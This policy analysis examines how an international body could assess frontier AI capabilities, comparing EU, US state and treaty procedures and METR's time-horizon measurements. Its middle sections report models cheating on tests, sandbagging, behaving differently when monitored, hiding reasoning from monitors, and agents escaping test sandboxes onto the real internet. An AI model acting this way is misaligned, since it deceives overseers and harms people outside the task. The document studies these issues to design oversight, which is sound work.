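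The network's members run joint tests and compare methods, so it produces new evidence, which neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel does. An institute can also examine a model before its release if the company agrees. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. The network has no treaty and can't make rules, and each institute answers to its own government. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

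A government that tests models can act on the results quickly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of concerns about their hacking abilities. No international body has comparable influence over release dates.

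Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to publish it. Other countries can't check the methods, use the results, or know whether the same standard will apply to the next model.

### Which rules a finding can change

Lawmakers expected some of their AI rules to go out of date and wrote in ways to revise them.

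| Rule | Who reviews the science | Who can change the rule | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: whether a particular model poses "systemic risk" | Scientific panel, Commission | Commission | None |
| EU: the computing threshold and other criteria | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Three months for objections, or six if extended |
| California: which models and developers the law covers | Department of Technology, every year | State legislature | None |
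| New York: duties of large developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services, every year | State legislature, with the office handling detailed regulations | None |
| Council of Europe: AI convention | No scientific body | All parties | None |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

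The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, with up to 60 members under rules the Commission adopted in 2025. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

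The Commission can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model, require the company to reduce the risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, which triggers the stricter duties. No scientific body in the four treaty regimes has such a short path from a finding to an order that binds a particular company. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and the Act sets no deadline, so the Commission could leave an awkward finding unanswered.

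The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so over time more highly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, through a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change binds companies in all 27 member states without approval from any national parliament.

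This closely resembles an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. The Commission can use the same procedure to revise Annex XIII of the Act, which lists other signs of systemic risk, such as benchmark results and the number of users. Annex XIII is therefore the closest thing in force to a technical annex on AI capabilities, though it is only EU law. The procedure can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one, and companies that find the threshold too low can press the Commission to raise it.

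#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, the scientific literature and accepted national and international standards. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

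A finding by the UN Panel or Bengio's team could enter California law through this review, since the department has to consider that kind of evidence. But the department can only advise. Changing a definition requires a new law, and companies will lobby the legislature over it. The department's position is therefore more like the OPCW board's than the ozone regime's, except that it gives its advice every year.

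New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and report every year. The office can also issue regulations to carry out the act, so it can change some details without waiting for the legislature. Both states' laws matter beyond their borders because the leading American developers do business there and are unlikely to write a separate safety policy for each state.

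#### Treaties

No binding treaty has a technical annex on AI capabilities. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess the risks. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

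The convention contains no thresholds, lists of models or limits, so even once it is in force, a finding about AI capabilities could not change anything specific in it. Its parties will meet in a conference that can discuss amendments, but an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it. The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, the area where governments are most likely to use frontier models for hacking or intelligence work.

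The two weapons conventions cover weapons that people make with AI's help, but neither limits how capable a model may be.

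## What an AI body would have to measure and who holds the evidence

A treaty that limited how capable AI models may be would need someone to measure what they can do. Measurement is easier under the chemical weapons and ozone treaties. A nerve agent has a fixed structure that separate laboratories can identify, and CFC-11 spreads through the air, so scientists in one country can measure another's emissions without asking anyone there. An AI capability has no fixed structure to identify, and the most capable models run on computers that outsiders can't reach.

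### How a capability test works

A capability assessment tries to establish what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or plan the synthesis of a toxin. The result depends on several choices by the testers:

- which version of the model they test, and whether its safeguards are on;
- which tools it gets, such as web search or the ability to run code, and what software (a "scaffold") guides it through long tasks;
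- how much effort they put in, including computing time, the number of attempts and their own skill at writing instructions;
- which tasks they set and what they count as success.

These choices can change the answer a good deal. According to a summary of findings by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) from techUK, a British trade association, scaffolds remain a key factor in advancing frontier AI capabilities. Agents with search or coding tools are also increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Any judgement about whether a model could help someone make a weapon therefore has to specify what tools the model would have.

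METR, the non-profit that investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, measures AI agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The test has four steps:

1. Testers collect tasks with results they can check, such as repairing a faulty program.
2. They time skilled people on the tasks, or estimate how long a person would need.
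3. They run the model on each task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds.
4. They fit a curve to the results and read off the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent.

The curve usually has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

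A model with a horizon of 27 hours can't do 27 hours of work reliably. If b were 1, it would complete 75 per cent of nine-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 81-hour tasks, and it would reach 95 per cent only on tasks of about 1.4 hours. An employer would care most about the 1.4-hour tasks, but someone assessing danger should look at the 81-hour ones, because an attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts at an 81-hour task would give about a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. Testers can measure how the success rate changes with task length, but governments would have to decide which point on that curve a rule should use.

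### How test results mislead

A test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. This took 14 months for Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when the section came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the section saturated. A far better model could now gain at most 2.4 points, so the test can't show how much better it is.

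Testers can write harder tasks, but the cost rises as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, testers in late 2027 would need tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, just to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Few organisations could afford to time several people on each of a hundred such tasks, so the results would depend more on estimates of how long the tasks take.

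Failure on a test is weak evidence that a model can't do something, because it shows only that these testers, with their tools and budget, didn't get the model to do it. Test results are therefore a lower bound on ability, and better instructions or more attempts may produce higher scores. Companies can also try much harder than outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing as the public does.

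Successful tests show the minimum a model can do only if the successes are genuine, so testers who miss cheating will overstate the model's abilities. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to read the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a nerve agent has the same properties whether or not a chemist is watching. In capability tests, the main worry is that a model will deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its analysis that models may notice tests more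 often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities.

The usual way to catch sandbagging is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. METR relied on this when it judged that GPT-5 probably wasn't holding back. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that this kind of evidence is weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the changes came faster than AISI had expected.

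AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model that can solve such long problems without writing anything down can do a lot of thinking that testers never see.

AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested models only under instruction, so its results don't show how often they hide their reasoning unprompted. The possibility is already a problem for an assessment body, because hidden reasoning would remove its best check on whether a low score is real.

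### The models outsiders can't test

Outsiders can buy an account to test a released model, but they can't test one that a company uses only internally, as the strongest models often are for months. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model that the company called only "Model 2". On 15 July, the report's cut-off date, Model 2 was the company's most capable model, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall.

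Leaving such models out can hide a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models' scores make that argument hard to defend. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel both work mostly from published research, so they would have had trouble seeing the acceleration.

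Companies' public statements don't fill the gap. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

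### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

METR is the closest thing to an outside inspector that an AI company has accepted. It published two evaluations of Anthropic on very different terms, a review of the company's safety claims on 20 October 2026 and an assessment of its pace of research on 5 November.

| | 20 October | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | How much is AI speeding up research at Anthropic? |
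| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal test scores, training data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To refuse requests and redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Conclusion | Probably, mainly because the models' abilities are limited | Models are improving about twice as fast as before |

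A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such models was low as of July. They based this mostly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This makes capability tests more important, because if a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, a test that understates its abilities undermines the argument that it is safe.

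The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a review can be published without redactions while the public still lacks important evidence.

METR had far more information for the November assessment. Its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs between 12 August and 29 October and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the scores of unreleased models. Brinsa reports that they worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

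Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

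METR also saw informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run, so the company speeds up much less. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason for an assessment body not to rely on developers' estimates of their own productivity.

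Most of the evidence that METR found more persuasive than the index is missing from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

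That description is fair. An outsider can check the published index, which is compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. Accepting the narrower conclusion requires trusting METR. A government that already wanted to act might accept it, but a company fighting a new rule would ask to see the evidence.

The findings were still uncomfortable for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

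Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can do this job, arguing that it is too close to Anthropic, too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

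Gyges wrote in September, before either review came out. METR has since been willing to criticise Anthropic, which counts against the charge that it is too close to the company. But his point about authority still holds, because Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the November assessment, and nothing in the arrangement would stop it from ending METR's access. A body whose findings had legal effect couldn't work if the company it was assessing could limit or end its access.

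### What a body would need

#### Access and answers

An AI body would need access to models from the time a company starts using them internally. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the public release. An evaluation at that stage is useful to future customers but late for anyone worried about what the model could do inside the company. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing just before release is therefore not enough.

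The AI body's testers should also be able to run the models. Company records cover only the tests the company chose to run, with its own tools and budget. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, so an assessor needs to be able to try something the company didn't.

The body would need a right to ask questions and see the data behind the answers. In May METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model. The reviewers found that the company had counted one missing response as a "no", an error that someone reading only the company's summary of the survey couldn't have found. They also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

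Questions can also lead a company to check its own records more closely. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that, while gathering material to share with METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth case. Answers can help a company too. In 2025, OpenAI's replies to a METR checklist made the evaluators more confident that their results for GPT-5 weren't misleading.

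#### Tests that others can repeat

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). To repeat a test, a second laboratory needs the exact version of the model, the same tools, the computing budget, the instructions and the scoring rules. The tasks are harder to share because, once public, they and their answers can end up in the text that companies use to train the next model. Laboratories would have to exchange tasks privately and keep replacing them.

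When two chemical laboratories disagree about a sample, at least one has probably made a mistake, but two laboratories testing the same AI model can get different results and both be right, because one may have found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. A malicious user needs only one method that works, so a body assessing danger should normally go by the highest result that others can confirm. It would therefore want laboratories to repeat each other's tests exactly, to catch errors and cheating, and then try their own methods, to see whether the model can do more than the earlier tests showed.

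This would be expensive. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

#### A signal from outside the companies

AI has no good equivalent of the air samples that exposed illegal CFC-11. The most obvious candidate is computing power, since large data centres are hard to hide and outsiders can estimate how much electricity they use. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so an observer who watched only data centres would have missed it.

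Other sources give only partial evidence. When an AI agent attacks another company, the victim has its own records, as Hugging Face did this summer. Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it and compare the results with what the company told assessors months earlier. A body could ask companies to submit their internal test results before release and then compare them with public tests. This check wouldn't cover models that are never released, but a company that had misreported earlier models would find it harder to get away with misreporting the next one.

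### Trade secrets and security

Companies have an interest in secrecy. Anthropic's staff know which training methods work and how much computing they take, and a competitor would learn a lot from either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, because publishing evidence of an acceleration could help other laboratories speed up too.

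This argument justifies withholding some evidence from the public, but only weakly supports withholding it from inspectors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it can't share all its safety information publicly, so it gives outsiders deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. The OPCW's inspectors have long worked in chemical plants under confidentiality rules. Rival AI companies have also accepted the same outsider, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all taking part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

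The remaining difficulty is that the company currently decides what counts as a secret, although it has an interest in hiding evidence that might lead to regulation. An international body could have a referee with access to the full text review disputed redactions, or let governments read a confidential version. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, but suggests that Congress subpoena the complete one.

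The security objection is that every outsider with access is another target for thieves and another source of accidents. METR disclosed in August that it had two security incidents in the first half of 2026 (METR 2026). In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it held far less valuable material then than a body with access to every leading company would.

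Accidents have done more harm. One outside partner had built the tests involved in all four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Government testers have made mistakes too. AISI gave agents internet access for a hacking test, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet controls and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most testing by the start of October.

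These cases justify strict rules for testers, but they don't show that companies would be safer without them, since OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's own tests this summer. Evaluators can also work without removing any material from the company. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require some redactions. This lowers the risk of theft, but it makes the evaluators more dependent on their host and their work harder for a second laboratory to repeat.

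Neither the United States nor China is likely to let experts chosen by the other examine its companies' best systems, particularly for their ability to help with hacking or weapons work. The White House already keeps its framework for evaluating frontier models secret. National institutes could instead test their own countries' models by shared methods and exchange only the results. Other countries would need some way to check the institutes' work, such as having each institute also run a shared set of tasks on the other country's public models.

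AISI wants common technical standards but has chosen to develop them with industry. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. Companies may cooperate more readily with testers who have no power over them. But a company with something to hide could still refuse, and a body would most need to see that company's models.

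## How often an AI body would have to report and who would act on its findings

Even a body with full access to the companies' models would have to publish its findings while they still roughly described the best systems. METR's latest figures give an idea of how long it would have. If time horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, they will grow by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) in T months.

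| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest evidence to publication, second International AI Safety Report | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| Between the UN Panel's yearly reports | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Start of the OPCW AI group's mandate to its report | 14 | 3.9 | 15 times |
| Between review conferences of the weapons treaties | 60 | 16.7 | 100,000 times |
| Start of the IPCC's sixth cycle to the last of its three working group reports, in April 2022 | 78 | 21.7 | 3.3 million times |

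At the present pace, the tasks that the best models can handle could become about 15 times as long during an inquiry like the OPCW's.

### Limits of the calculation

The last two rows are not forecasts. A horizon 100,000 times today's 27 hours would be about 1,400 years of full-time work, and nobody could set a task that long or time a person on it.

The pace has also changed before. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. The doubling time is now about 110 days. If horizons doubled every seven months, they would grow 3.3 times in a year instead of ten, and 380 times in five years instead of 100,000. The calculation can therefore help a body choose between yearly and quarterly reports, but it is almost no help in predicting the state of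 the world at the next review conference.

The horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

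Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

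METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how they use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Models are also weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

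Above all, a time horizon doesn't measure danger. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, called its link to real-world impact unclear. A model that can't work on anything for an hour could still give a would-be poisoner the one step they were missing. An AI body would have to track dangerous abilities separately, and each could advance at its own pace. Hacking is the most likely to follow METR's trend, because developers find it easiest to train models on tasks that a program can check, and a program can check whether a break-in worked.

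### A timetable

Just before a new report comes out, governments are relying on evidence as old as the gap between reports plus the time it took to write the last one. At METR's current rate, four possible schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Time to write | Oldest evidence in use | Growth in time horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 2 months | 14 months | 15 times |
| Twice a year | 2 months | 8 months | 4.7 times |
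| Every three months | 1 month | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| Monthly | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |

Monthly reports would mostly describe noise, because METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, but the measurements probably can't support reports more often than about every three months. Published suggestions include both longer and shorter intervals. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and found one that would reconsider its limits at a yearly meeting in Geneva, while other researchers wanted revisions as often as every couple of months.

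A quarterly update can't also explain the methods, weigh disagreements and say how confident the experts are. The body would need four kinds of work:

- **Continuous testing** by a permanent staff, who also write new tasks before models master the old ones.
- **Short reports on request**, within six weeks, which is somewhat faster than the OPCW board's reply on new nerve agents.
- **A capability update** every three months, with figures and little else.
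- **A full assessment** every year, which outside scientists review and which recommends any changes to the rules.

An AI body would not need a very large staff. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, and it covered one question at one company. Repeating work on that scale every quarter for five companies and three dangerous abilities would take about 36 people, and more if they ran all the tests themselves.

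Some events should start a short report even if no government asks for one:

- A developer begins using a model internally that scores clearly above anything in the last update.
- An AI system escapes from a test or damages someone else's computers.
- The best models get nearly everything right on a test that a rule depends on.
- A new training method greatly reduces the computing power that a given ability requires.

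The last of these has happened before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress at once.

The treaty should define these events in terms that staff can check, so that nobody has to negotiate over whether one has occurred. Companies would also have to report incidents. Scholefield and colleagues consider these reports crucial because the public and politicians may respond only to concrete harm.

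Quick reports are of little use if governments meet only once a year. A small council of parties would have to consider each update within, say, 30 days and publicly accept or reject any recommended change. Governments would still be free to disagree, but they could no longer reject a finding by leaving it off the agenda.

### Proposals for an assessment body

Several groups have proposed bodies that would do part of this work. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks, modelled partly on the IPCC and the ozone treaty's science panel. They expected the main difficulties to be the shortage of research on advanced AI and attempts to politicise the work. They also suggested a separate organisation to set safety standards, help countries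 apply them and perhaps check compliance, but doubted that its standards could keep up with the technology.

The UN Panel now does much of what they wanted the commission to do, but no body does the job of the standards organisation. Keeping the two bodies separate protects the scientists from some political pressure. It also adds a handover between them, the stage at which the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention lost most of their time over Novichok agents.

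Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked that the IPCC draws on many independent models and presents one overall view. But they thought its reliance on consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates of risk, and they expected AI developers to press for such estimates too. They also wanted a neutral centre where companies could quickly share information about risks. Such a centre would suit urgent warnings better than a body like the IPCC, although companies are unlikely to volunteer evidence that could lead to new rules for them.

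Bommasani wants researchers to organise the work themselves through NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference. He distinguishes gathering evidence from forming a consensus among scientists. The International AI Safety Report already does the first well, but he thought nobody was doing the second when he wrote, before the UN created its Panel. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and it already runs much of its reviewing online, so it could reach far more experts than a panel of 40. It would also be less exposed to diplomacy than the AI summits, whose tone changed with the American administration.

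NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and company researchers attend in large numbers. Bommasani thinks it could manage this influence much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, because a biased consensus could affect every company's legal duties, not just one paper as a biased review does. A conference could still help with the yearly assessment by identifying which findings most researchers accept, though it has no way to see unpublished models.

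The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favours a system centred on the United Nations. It borrows from several fields, including nuclear inspections, the IPCC's repeated assessments and the World Trade Organization's binding dispute settlement. It also says the world lacks an agile, coordinated way to respond to AI risks. A UN system would give every country a voice, but the General Assembly could not agree on detailed working principles for its own Panel.

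Treaty proposals go further and attach legal duties to a threshold, usually the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four give a figure, and the level above which those four would ban training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Such a wide range is a reason to put the number in an annex, where the parties can correct it.

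Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of government AI institutes set and revise the threshold. The institutes would audit models above it during development, and governments would have to pause any project that the institutes judged an unacceptable risk. These institutes already exist and employ people who can test models. But each answers to its own government. An institute may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so it would have to trust the other institutes' results for foreign models.

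### One threshold under four procedures

Suppose a treaty requires outside tests for any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. On 1 March 2028, the treaty's scientific body finds that a new method produces the same abilities with a third of the computing, so the threshold should fall to about 3.3 × 10^25. A government proposes the change the same day. The date the change takes effect depends on which regime's procedures the treaty has copied.

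| Procedure | What happens | New threshold in force |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The treaty has no annex, so the parties need an amendment. They discuss it at the review conference of 2032. | After 2032, and only for states that accept it |
| Chemical weapons | The change passes unless a party objects. | February 2029, or about November 2029 with delays like those over Novichok agents |
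| Climate | The yearly conference must agree by consensus. | No fixed date, or mid-2039 at the pace of the methane value |
| Ozone | The parties adjust the limit at their November meeting, by vote if necessary. | Between May and July 2029 |

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could respond sooner if a review conference met shortly after the finding, by declaring that the treaty's general duties covered models trained by the new method. The declaration would help in a legal argument, but a company still would not know from it whether it had to submit a model for testing.

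On paper, the chemical weapons procedure is slightly faster than the ozone one. It is also easier to obstruct, since a party could object that a threshold for which companies face tests is a policy matter rather than a technical detail. The ozone procedure expressly covers changes to limits, and its parties can vote. But proposals are due six months before each meeting. If the finding had come in June instead of March, the proposal would have had to wait for the November 2029 meeting, and the new threshold would have taken effect in about May 2030.

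None of the four procedures is fast enough to set the correct threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. Ho and colleagues give almost the same rate, a tenfold fall every two years. If that continued, the chemical weapons procedure would set a threshold of 3.3 × 10^25 when the correct one was already about 1.1 × 10^25.

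A better annex would include a schedule under which the threshold fell, for example, to a third of its level each year for three years unless the parties decided otherwise. They would then need the adjustment procedure only for surprises. The ozone parties similarly agreed on phase-out steps many years ahead. If a government blocked every decision, the rule would become stricter instead of outdated. But the schedule would have to end or come up for renewal after a few years, because it would eventually cover small models that pose no danger.

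To deal with surprises faster, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets the head of the technical body change a computing threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a council of governments approves it. Rules usually take effect only after governments have finished discussing them, and none of the four treaty regimes gives a technical official this much power.

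The annex could instead base its threshold on what a model can do. If the threshold were a time horizon of 100 hours, public models would cross it around June 2027 at METR's current rate. But if the horizon estimate were off by a factor of 2.3, that date would move by about four months in either direction, and a company whose model scored 105 hours would point to the error bars. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. He suggests tests that would settle the question for policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon.

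Using both kinds of threshold makes sense. A company knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, so a computing threshold can determine which models to test. The test results can then determine what the company has to do.

### Who should sit on it

The ozone treaty's technology panel benefits from industry experts, and an AI body would have even more reason to include them. Company researchers know which training methods work, and some developers argue that they can elicit a model's full abilities better than outsiders can. Companies already help write proposals for governing AI. The World Internet Conference lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, and Ho's co-authors included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

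But rivalry between companies, the ozone panel's main safeguard, would protect an AI body less, because all the leading AI developers would gain from a high threshold and an easy test. Many of their employees also own shares whose value could change with a single finding, so disclosing these holdings would not be enough alone.

One solution is to divide the work. Company experts could sit on temporary groups that study methods, answer questions and point out errors in drafts, but they would not vote on where a threshold should be or whether a model had crossed it. The members who vote would hold no shares in AI developers and would wait a year or two before taking a job with one. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar division for audits, in which private firms run routine tests and public bodies with security clearance handle the most sensitive ones.

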